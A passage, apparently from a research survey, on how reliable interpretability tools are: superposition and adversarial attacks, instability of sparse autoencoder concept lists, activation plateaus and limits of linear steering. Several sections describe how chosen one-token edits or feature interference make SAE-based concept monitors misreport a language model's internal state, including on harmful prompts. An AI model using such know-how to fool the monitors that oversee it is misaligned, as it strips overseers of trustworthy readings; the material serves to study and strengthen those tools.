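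This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s) is the gradient of the target's lead, and a gradient attack should find it whether or not the features overlap. Attacks that do not use the network's gradient are more informative. With ninety classes, an attack that estimates the gradient from the scores alone reached 0.79, and a random search reached 0.55.

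The best evidence comes from varying the overlap. When m equalled k, the network gave every class a separate direction at right angles to the rest, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because only a real change in which total is largest could then change the prediction. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 per cent for two classes to 75.8 for four, 31.0 for six and 11.1 for eight. With five dimensions it fell more slowly, from 92.0 per cent for five classes to 33.5 for twenty. Adding classes also makes the task harder, so these declines may not be due to overlap alone. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

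### Why the same attack can fool two networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, possibly because their features overlap in similar ways. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves every inner product between them unchanged. Two networks that differ only by such a rotation therefore have the same best attacks, even though their activations differ.

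Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to be active together. They trained ten networks from different random starts in each of three conditions, then compared the pattern of angles between class directions for every pair of networks within a condition. With independent inputs, the networks arranged their classes differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. With inputs correlated in pairs, the arrangements were more alike, and 33 per cent transferred. In the third condition, the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to be active together. Almost all the networks learned the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between the patterns of angles was 0.18, 0.47 and 0.92 in the three conditions.

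### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. They trained these models on small photographs and inserted a narrow layer of m dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated two lists with one entry per class. The first estimates from the gradient how much the change in the pixels shifts each class's score. The second gives the overlap of each class direction with w_t − w_s, which depends only on the last layer's weights. They left the correct class and the target class out of both lists, because any successful attack must affect those two, and measured the correlation between the remaining entries.

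On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Dimensions m | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between the lists | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

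The correlation rose as the layer narrowed, including on three other image datasets and with two other network designs. So in the narrowest layers, much of how an attack changes the scores of classes other than its source and target can be predicted from the last layer's weights alone. For example, when an attack changed a network's prediction from truck to car, it also raised the score for ship and lowered the one for horse.

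Some of this rise would occur even if attacks did not exploit overlap. A successful attack has to move the activation at least partly towards w_t − w_s. A random movement that does so has an average cosine similarity with w_t − w_s of about 0.64 in two dimensions but 0.26 in ten, because a smaller space has fewer other directions to move in.

The last column of the table, accuracy under attack, is harder for the theory to explain. In the toy task, giving every class its own dimension stopped the attacks. In the vision transformer, the same step cut the average overlap to a fifth but raised accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve with width, from 50.2 to 77.2 per cent, so Stevinson and colleagues take the flat column as a sign that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. That inference is reasonable, but the column also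 implies that overlap between the class directions was not the main reason these attacks kept succeeding. The cause may be overlap in earlier layers or something else. This attack brought every version close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so a weaker one might have revealed a larger difference.

Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, can also crowd features together, even without a narrow layer, because it encourages a network to use fewer dimensions than it has. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with activations of 384 dimensions and no narrow layer. With stronger weight decay, 6 dimensions rather than 29 covered 95 per cent of the variation, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This shows that ordinary training can change the form of attacks, but not that it makes them more successful.

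Networks don't always arrange the classes in the same way, which also limits the explanation of transfer. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged them in much the same way each time, with similar classes such as cat and dog close together. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of other images, it reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy and the classes were about evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. If attacks transfer because networks share an arrangement, they should transfer less well between these pretrained networks.

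### How much of the problem superposition explains

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The toy experiments support this, since overlap created vulnerability in them and nothing in them excludes other causes. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, which may be interference in a layer where features overlap heavily and something else where they overlap little. Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause. Rival explanations include the accumulation of many tiny pixel changes in a nearly linear network, and patterns in the data that predict the label but that people do not notice.

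These accounts are partly compatible. Small changes can add up in a linear network, and the overlaps determine which changes add up in a harmful direction. The main question is whether interference still matters in a large network after the other weaknesses are gone. Existing experiments cannot settle this because they mostly study the last layer, where researchers can read the class directions from the weights. In earlier layers, they would first have to find the features, and an error in finding them could look like interference.

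Shi and colleagues reach a similarly limited conclusion in their September 2026 survey. They accept that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but consider it unresolved how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally. They found no measurement, for any trained network, of how many features from a stated list can be recovered per dimension, and no method that reduces superposition without reducing what the network can do. Widening a layer until every feature has its own dimension works in a toy task, but only because the task's designers know how many features there are.

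### Active features without their concepts

In the equation for reading feature j, v_j·h can be high even when a_j is zero. An explanation that relies on this reading can therefore treat a feature as active when its concept is absent from the input. Testing a probe on ordinary inputs will usually miss this error, because those inputs rarely contain the combinations of features that cause it.

Wilkinson and Anley produced such a case with handwritten digits in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*. They trained a small network with two branches. One classified digits directly from a layer of features, and the other compressed those features into two dimensions and restored them before classifying. The second branch was nearly as accurate on ordinary digits, at 94.3 per cent compared with 95.8 for the first. In the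 two-dimensional layer, the directions for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. Wilkinson and Anley drew a black-and-white figure by hand that combined a 3 with a 0. Only features for 3 and 0 were active before the compression. Afterwards, the features for 5 were active, and the second branch classified the figure as a 5.

The feature directions were enough to plan the figure, which needed no precise pixel values. It was not strictly an adversarial example, because anyone can see that it is not an ordinary digit.

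Wilkinson and Anley also looked in the language model Gemma 2 for enough overlap to do this, using the directions of a published sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 entries. On average, an entry's largest cosine similarity with another entry was 0.49, and its 27th largest was 0.25. They infer that any four of these 27 entries, active together, could add as much to a feature's reading as the feature itself. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the overlap comes from related meanings, and a sparse autoencoder reads features along different directions from those it uses to rebuild the activation. An attacker would also have to get the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between words, to bring all four features together at one word.

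Overlap also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe how a weight that appears to link two features may partly reflect overlap between their directions and those of other features, so it may not belong to any mechanism the network uses. They consider this a central obstacle to moving from circuits that explain single examples to circuits that describe a model in general.

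Whether a false reading makes an explanation wrong depends on whether the explanation describes the network or its input. In the digit network, the later layers received the same false signal as the researcher, so it was true that the features for 5 were active and produced the answer, even though the image did not contain a 5. If later layers filter out the interference, as they would in a network with error correction, the reading misdescribes the network too. A monitor that checks a language model for a dangerous concept must also be right about the input, and a stable reading along one direction cannot guarantee that.

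## How stable are the concepts that sparse autoencoders report?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the whole activation from a dictionary of directions, whereas a probe reads the activation along only one. Researchers attach a concept to each direction in the dictionary. Many recent SAEs use a hard cut-off to select directions, so a small change in the activation can replace one concept with another.

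### From an activation to a list of concepts

An SAE's encoder gives every dictionary entry a score. The scores are p = W_enc h + b_enc, where h is the activation, W_enc has one row per entry and b_enc is a list of offsets. A selection rule then sets most of the scores to zero, and the remaining ones become the coefficients z. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its coefficient and adds the results to approximate h.

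A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score, and a training penalty on the coefficients prevents most scores from being positive. JumpReLU and top-k SAEs instead make the hard cuts described earlier. JumpReLU keeps scores above a learned threshold for each entry, and top-k keeps the k largest scores.

One public top-k SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M, for example, keeps 16 of its 32,768 entries for each token.

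The entries come without labels, so researchers usually collect texts that activate an entry and ask a language model what the texts have in common. They then check whether another model can use that description to predict which new texts activate the entry. The explanation of an activation is the list of labels, such as "adverbs of frequency" or "percent symbols", for the entries with nonzero coefficients.

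### Why the list jumps

Suppose an SAE has three entries, labelled contracts, insurance and courts. Their directions are at right angles, so an activation's three coordinates are also its scores. A top-2 rule keeps the two largest scores.

| Activation | Coefficients | Concepts reported | Part left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.51, 0.50) | (0.90, 0.51, 0) | contracts, insurance | (0, 0, 0.50) |
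| (0.90, 0.50, 0.51) | (0.90, 0, 0.51) | contracts, courts | (0, 0.50, 0) |

The activations are 0.014 apart and their coefficients are 0.72 apart, which is 51 times as far. If the second and third scores were 0.5005 and 0.5000 and changed places, the ratio would be about 1,000. The ratio has no upper limit, so a top-k SAE has no finite Lipschitz constant. A ReLU SAE would keep all three scores, and its coefficients would move exactly as far as the activation. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes that an SAE is Lipschitz whenever the function it applies to each score is Lipschitz, as ReLU is. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), random noise added before the top-k cut scrambled the selection and destroyed the reconstruction.

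In the table, the unexplained part jumps too, and it almost exactly cancels the jump in the coefficients because the network's own activation has barely changed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found the same pattern in five public pairs of top-k SAEs, each pair covering two neighbouring layers of a Pythia model. Removing one active entry's contribution at the earlier layer changed which entries the later SAE selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Weakening the entry by a tenth changed the selection in 19 to 25 per cent. When an entry joined or left the selection, its coefficient typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as its score.

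These entries represented a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation, and the unexplained part cancelled the excess. Li then predicted the new coefficients, once with an updated list of entries and once with the old list. Updating the list cut the median error in the coefficients from 0.74 to 0.12 of the true change. But when Li put the predicted coefficients back into the model and left the unexplained part unchanged, the updated list gave worse predictions of the model's choice between verb forms. Its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the old list and 0.237 for assuming no effect. A new list of concepts can therefore overstate how much the model has changed.

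ReLU reduces these jumps, but the list of labels can still change. In a ReLU pair that Li tested, removing an entry pushed at least one other entry across zero in 69 per cent of cases, although these crossings made up only 5 per cent of the squared change in the coefficients. In a report that gives labels without coefficients, a tiny crossing would look like a concept appearing or disappearing.

### Changing one token

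A separate group, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how far someone could change the list by editing the text. They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B with JumpReLU SAEs and Llama 3 8B with a top-k SAE. The dictionaries had between about 16,000 and 131,000 entries. The texts came from four datasets:

- AdvBench, with harmful instructions paired with harmless prompts;
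- AG News, with business headlines paired with sports headlines;
- SST2, with positive sentences paired with negative ones;
- a generated set pairing texts on art and the humanities with texts on science and technology.

For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, they chose 200 pairs of texts whose concept lists had little in common. They added the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the activation at the end. Their main measure, concept overlap, is the fraction of the k most active entries that two texts share. If k is 50 and the lists share 15 entries, the overlap is 30 per cent. Each edit either replaced one token or added one at the end. They tried every position in turn and averaged the results, so the best single edit to a text could have a larger effect than these averages.

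They compared ordinary synonym swaps with edits chosen to disturb the list. For the synonym swaps, a language model wrote 50 versions of each text, replacing one word in each.

| | Chosen edits | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original list | about 20–30% | 66–73% |
| Selected active concepts switched off | about 90% | 0% |
| Least active concepts switched on | almost never | 0% |

Chosen edits could also nearly double the overlap with the list of an unrelated text. The zero in the last row means little because even chosen edits failed there, probably because many of those entries never activate on any text. The zero above it is more informative because the synonym test used each text's most active entries, which chosen edits could usually switch off but no synonym did. The 30 per cent of the list that synonyms replaced must therefore have been other entries, probably weaker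 ones near the cut-off. Concept overlap does not show this difference because it counts every entry equally. It also applies its own top-k cut, even to a JumpReLU SAE.

### Whether the model changed too

The edits might have changed the model's activations, in which case the SAE should report different concepts. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe for each dataset to detect its general concept, such as whether a prompt is harmful. The probes were at least 90 per cent accurate on the original texts. On 600 edited texts per probe, the miss rate rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the edits changed the concepts the SAE reported without substantially altering the model's internal representations.

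That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A linear probe detects movement only along its own direction, so the activation can move far at right angles to it without affecting the probe's output. For example, replacing "oil" with "gold" in a business headline should change the list of concepts but not the output of a probe for business news. In an appendix, Li and colleagues suggest that small changes to a text can cause disproportionate changes in the activations, which may explain why chosen edits disrupt the list more in deeper layers. If so, part of the failure lies in the encoding link, between text and activation, rather than in the SAE. Reporting how far each edit moved the activation, compared with the distance between unrelated texts, would help to separate these two sources of failure.

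Their framework also assumes that the number of edited tokens tracks the change in meaning. They state this as a two-sided bound,

L₁ d(x, y) ≤ difference in meaning ≤ L₂ d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is the smallest number of token changes that turns text x into text y. Adding "not" to "the treatment is safe" reverses the meaning with one change. The upper bound can still hold if L₂ is large enough, but then it no longer guarantees that a small edit preserves the meaning. The lower bound fails for synonyms, which change a token and leave the meaning almost the same. The problem is most serious for the AG News headlines, where one token is a tenth to a fifth of the text. Li and colleagues also asked the models to summarise some of the edited texts, and the summaries rarely mentioned the new token. This gives some support to the view that the main meaning survived.

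The synonym result depends less on this assumption, so it is better evidence of instability in ordinary use. But some entries may represent a particular word or spelling, and those should switch off when the word changes.

### Which concepts survive rewording

For each entry they tested in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activate the entry, asked it for ten similar ones, and measured the share of the new texts that also activated the entry. For JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, this share averaged 92 to 94 per cent with 65,000 entries and 85 to 87 per cent with a million. These averages overstate how reliably the full set of entries responds to similar texts, because they leave out entries that were too rare or that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which made up 79 per cent of the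 entries in the million-entry SAEs.

Some entries with clear labels were still unreliable. Of 1,347 entries with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 of these responded to at most a fifth. Poorly matched texts do not explain these failures. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate an entry as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of other real examples.

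Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, traced such failures to the top-k cut. They paraphrased texts and checked which entries of a GPT-2 SAE stayed active. Of the active entries closest to the cut-off, 94.1 per cent dropped out, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest above it. One rarely active entry ranked 128th, the last place on the list, with a score only 0.022 above the cut-off, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. Distance from the cut-off predicted which entries would drop out with an AUROC of 73 per cent at this layer, so it matters but is not the only factor.

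When Huang and colleagues raised k, the number of entries kept, from 32 to 128, the share of rare entries that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, although the reconstructions improved. Scores are closer together further down the ranking, so more entries are nearly tied at the cutoff of a longer list. Dictionary size made almost no difference to survival. Tian and colleagues instead found that survival improved when more entries were active and worsened in larger dictionaries. Differences in method could explain the conflicting results. Tian and colleagues looked for activity at individual tokens, mostly in JumpReLU SAEs, while Huang and colleagues applied a top-k SAE to the average activation of a whole text.

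Averages over many texts can be reliable even when the list of active SAE entries for a single text is not. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected SAE entries for five personality traits by comparing how often they were active in 500 pairs of texts per trait. After a language model had paraphrased all the texts, the selected entries still passed the same tests. The entry for conscientiousness was active in 349 texts that showed the trait and 20 that did not. This supports using SAEs to compare large collections of text, but a monitor that must judge a single prompt cannot average over many texts.

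### Training SAEs to be more stable

One remedy is to train on paraphrases. Huang and colleagues added a penalty that applies when an entry active on a text fails to stay clearly ahead of its nearest competitors on a paraphrase. On new texts, the penalty raised the survival rate of rare entries in GPT-2 from 46.7 to 55.5 per cent, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The rate rose by only 1.7 points in a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B. Simply widening the gap at the cut-off quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered the survival rate.

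Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30 per cent of the tokens in the training texts with an ellipsis to prevent absorption. Absorption occurs when a general entry such as "starts with S" stays inactive because a more specific one is active. It fell in most settings, and probes trained on the SAE's coefficients did slightly better on unfamiliar kinds of text, by 1.5 points for Pythia-160M and 2.4 for Gemma 2 2B. These tests do not show whether the concepts would resist an edit chosen to change them.

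Replacing the hard cut with a continuous rule removes the jumps, but overlapping directions can still make the coefficients unstable. Suppose two active directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Moving the activation by 0.01 along the difference between them changes the best-fitting coefficients by about 0.07 each, in opposite directions. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to limit this effect. It proves that the ideal coefficients are then a Lipschitz function of the activation, though the encoder only approximates them. The paper's experiments measured reconstruction and the number of entries that never activate, among other things, but not whether concepts persist when the text changes.

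### Different dictionaries from the same data

The explanation of an activation can change even if the activation does not, because retraining the SAE may produce different entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same entry in the other SAE. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their entries, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Many of the unshared entries had clear labels. Larger dictionaries generally have a smaller proportion of matching entries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), that proportion fell from 91.8 per cent in a dictionary of 512 entries to 54.5 per cent in one of 32,768.

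Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer. About 52 per cent of entries reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. ReLU SAEs with a similar number of active entries were much more stable, with 81 per cent of entries in the first group and 0.3 per cent in the second, but they explained 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for top-k.

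Removing the entries that rarely reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the reproducible ones. Together, the rarely reappearing entries covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The runs seem to divide that region differently, as two people might describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. A claim about the region could therefore hold across runs even if a claim about any one entry would not.

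Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, made individual entries more reproducible by penalizing large weights. In top-k SAEs for a version of Pythia-70M, the fraction of usable entries that were shared rose from under 2 to about 35 per cent. However, about 90 per cent of the dictionary stopped working, and they suspect that much of the gain came from the smaller dictionary. They did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison.

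Checking whether an SAE's entries reappear across training runs can reveal a failure that readable labels don't show. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the entries could still receive high interpretability scores, but few reappeared across runs. Shi and colleagues report a similar weakness in several standard evaluations, where SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

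## Are nearby activations processed alike inside language models?

A stable list of concepts does little to help predict a language model's behaviour if the later layers respond erratically to the activation the list describes. To test for this, researchers move the model's activations in small steps and record how its output changes.

### Identical and nearly identical activations

The later layers of a network are a fixed function of the state they receive, so if two inputs produce exactly the same state at some layer, everything after that layer is the same for both. Suppose a researcher labels an activation "a question about contracts" because legal questions produce it, and someone then finds a string of nonsense that produces it too. The label is wrong as a description of the nonsense, but the researcher can still correctly predict that the model will process it as it does legal questions,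 because the later layers receive the same state in both cases.

This argument holds only for the whole state. In a transformer, that means the residual stream at every token position, because later attention layers also use earlier positions. Two prompts whose activations match only at the last token can still lead to different outputs.

Logic alone guarantees much less about activations that are close but not identical. Most language models compute a continuous function of their activations, so a small enough change always has a small effect, but continuity doesn't determine how small the change must be. Models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks lack even this guarantee, because a tiny change can alter which sub-networks they use. How similarly a model processes nearby activations therefore has to be measured.

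### Flat regions with sharp boundaries

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated early activations of GPT-2 towards random directions while keeping their length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. A rotation that large moves an activation by 68 per cent of its length (2 sin 20°). They found no such "activation plateau" around random vectors put in place of real activations.

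Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus on the theory that a network with overlapping features (superposition) needs error correction to suppress interference between them. In a comment on the report, Lawrence Chan objected that a well-behaved model would show plateaus even without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that the results fit more than one theory, but still thought some kind of error correction was needed to explain them.

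In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved one prompt's activation towards another's. They took the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt, calling the two activations A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replacing A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final activation moved as a fraction of its movement at α = 1. This fraction would rise in a straight line if the later layers responded evenly. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", it stayed low, jumped, and levelled off. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

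They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In untrained models the curves were almost straight. The jump became steeper during training and was steeper in larger models, up to the largest OLMo and Qwen2 models they tested, which have 7 billion parameters. When they changed the activation after the seventh layer instead of the first, the jump was gentler but still clear.

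The straight path explains little of this steepness. The path passes closer to the origin in the middle, so the activation's direction changes fastest there, and direction matters most because transformers normalize away most of an activation's length. For two activations at right angles, this would make the middle of the curve about 1.3 times as steep as the average, but some of the measured curves were more than 10 times as steep.

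Janiak and colleagues also suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, because the curve was nearly straight for similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". But a curve can also be straight just because the two activations are close together. Any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, and because they divide by the total movement, every curve ends at 1 however little the output changed. In their larger sample, the pairs with the straightest curves consistently shared their last token, even when they had nothing else in common, as with "And when the" and "how much I am in the". After one layer, the regions seem to follow the last token more than the meaning of the passage.

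The regions are much larger than the linear pieces into which ReLU units divide a network's input space. Qwen2 has smooth gates instead of ReLUs, so Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last layer changed sign between two prompts. They found hundreds or thousands of changes along paths that typically crossed one region boundary. A network can therefore respond almost evenly across many pieces, because neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope.

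### How the layers build a plateau

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect through GPT-2 Large by recording the activations at every layer after the change. They found that each layer flattened the plateaus a little and sharpened the boundary between them. The number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most. Small effects can build up over many layers. For example, if every layer shrank distances inside a region by a tenth and stretched distances across a boundary by a fifth, then after 30 layers the distances inside a region would be 4 per cent of their original size and those across a boundary would be 237 times their original size. The next layer can therefore process nearby activations similarly even when the network as a whole processes them very differently.

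Each transformer layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. When Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the MLP outputs at their average along the path, the plateaus disappeared, but fixing the attention outputs changed little. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without normalization layers. The MLPs were most sensitive to their inputs where the output jumped.

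Not every point that resembles a real activation is surrounded by a plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the dictionary entries of an SAE. The most careful version matched how often the entries are normally active, how strong they are and the angles between the strongest entry and the rest. These imitations worked almost as well as real activations when used as targets. When a real activation was pushed towards another real one, the output changed fastest after an average distance of about 20.6, compared with 21.7 towards an imitation and 26.2 towards a random point. When the imitations were used as starting points, the plateaus around them were weaker than those around real activations. The SAE's reconstruction error accounted for little of this difference. Two activations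 can therefore have similar SAE descriptions and still differ in how much a disturbance changes the output of later layers.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar difference in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They passed circles of activations through several layers and measured how fast the output changed with the angle. Real activations lay in stretches of slow change, which they call basins, and a barrier of fast change separated one real activation from another. Artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations, also lay in basins, but pairs of them usually shared one. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 94 to 99.6 per cent.

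A patched activation or an SAE reconstruction can therefore be close to real activations, and match their statistics, without receiving the same treatment.

### Irregular decisions on simple tasks

Sharp changes also appear when researchers vary the prompt. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, studied how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. They gave models 128 labelled points in a plane, from two classes that a straight line separates, and asked them to classify each of 2,500 other points on a grid. Conventional classifiers divided the plane along a smooth line. The language models, which ranged from 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o, divided it into fragments and often gave neighbouring points different labels. Larger models and more examples improved accuracy but did not make the boundaries smoother.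 These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Labels can fragment without steep changes inside the model, because a small change can flip a label wherever the two classes are nearly tied. Zhao and colleagues found that storing Llama 2 7B's weights at lower precision flipped labels mainly in these areas.

The boundaries may also be rough because of how the model encodes the coordinates, which it receives as text. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 similar tasks. The boundaries became smoother when they adjusted the attention layers or the layer that turns tokens into vectors, but not when they adjusted only the final layer.

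### Are feature directions more sensitive than others?

The experiments on plateaus mostly used random directions or differences between whole activations, but interpretability researchers care more about directions that stand for a concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the later layers treat concept directions differently. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement exceeds a threshold, which they set for each pair of directions at half the maximum movement along the less responsive one.

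For each pair, they measured the breaking angle along both directions and along mixtures of the two. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the breaking angles along the two directions alone, and s the sine for a mixture at an angle φ to the first. Their model is

(s cos φ / s₁)^p + (s sin φ / s₂)^p = 1,

and they chose the exponent p that fitted the measurements best. If only the overall size of a push matters, p is 2, and a mixture of two equally sensitive directions breaks the plateau just as early as either alone. If the later layers respond to each direction separately, p is larger, because a mixture contains less of each. An even mixture then needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, which approaches 1.41 as p grows.

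They tested three kinds of candidate feature. The first, a contrastive direction, is the average difference between activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second is a direction found by MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The third is one of the most active entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For comparison, they used random directions, average differences between activations for unrelated prompts, and the principal components (PCA), along which activations vary most. The last column of the table is calculated from the formula.

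| Directions | Median p | Extra push needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE entries | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Unrelated differences | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| PCA | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and many changes to the set-up, including different layers, thresholds and output measures. One model was from the Gemma family, which Janiak and colleagues had named as an exception to their results. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

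An exponent above 2 matters for the theory of error correction. With p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares. A matrix with no more nonzero eigenvalues than the layer has dimensions can describe this sum. If there are more features than dimensions, such a response can't favour every feature over the mixtures, but a response with a larger exponent can.

The measured preference is slight, though, at less than 5 per cent of the push. Individual directions differed far more from one another: by one measure of the output, the most responsive was about 70 times as sensitive as the least. The exponent doesn't reflect these differences because the formula divides the push along each direction by that direction's breaking point. In a separate comparison, at every angle, pushes along the directions for wealth and gender moved the output more than random pushes did for at least 63 per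 cent of the texts.

The true preference may be stronger if the candidate directions only approximate the model's real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this on a small network trained to remove noise, whose features they knew. The exponents were 3 to 3.4 for the true features, or 12 to 15 per cent of extra push, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so the result is better evidence for the method than for any estimate about language models. They also caution that, in preliminary searches, some directions with high exponents did not otherwise behave like features, and that plateaus might reflect general robustness to noise rather than error correction.

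### How far a linear reading holds

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation to change the model's behaviour. Researchers often read the result linearly, so that twice the push should give twice the effect. Let L(a) be the model's prediction error after a push of size a along some direction, and let g, h and t be its first three derivatives at a = 0. For small pushes,

L(a) − L(0) ≈ ga + ha²/2 + ta³/6.

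The linear reading keeps only ga. To limit the other two terms to a fraction τ of it, even if they have the same sign, we need |h|a²/2 + |t|a³/6 ≤ τ|g|a. Dividing by a gives the largest safe push as the positive solution of

|h|a/2 + |t|a²/6 = τ|g|.

With g = 1, h = 2, t = 3 and τ = 0.5, this becomes a² + 2a − 1 = 0, so a = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. At that push, the linear term is 0.41 and the other two add 0.21. At a push of 1, the linear reading predicts a change of 1, but the three terms together give 2.5.

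*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a single-author post from May 2026, tested this rule on eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs for each. The directions came from seven methods, with random directions as a baseline. In cases where the predicted and measured safe pushes both had definite values, the correlation between them ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across models. At a push of 1, the linear reading failed on at least 52 per cent of inputs in each of the 43 combinations of model, layer and method, with a median failure rate of 92 per cent.

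The rule compares the curved terms with the linear one, so it can also fail where the output is almost flat, such as in the middle of a plateau. With g = 0.001, h = 0.1 and t = 0, the safe push is 0.01, yet a push of 0.5 changes the prediction error by only 0.013. The 92 per cent figure therefore does not mean that the models responded wildly to that share of pushes. In terms of the two standard smoothness conditions, the test concerns the change in the gradient, not the size of the response.

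The rule is also a poor guide to how large a push should be. In an unlearning task, a fixed push removed a model's dangerous knowledge without harming its other abilities, although it was 3.1 to 53.7 times as large as the rule allowed, depending on the tolerance τ. With the rule's pushes, the model kept more of the dangerous knowledge and its other abilities still fell below the required level. The rule did better at steering a chat model's personality, where one AI judge preferred its results to those of the strongest fixed push on 37 of 45 prompts. Two other judges preferred them on 29 and 21. A push outside the linear range can therefore work, but the slope at the starting point no longer explains why.

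### Attribution patching

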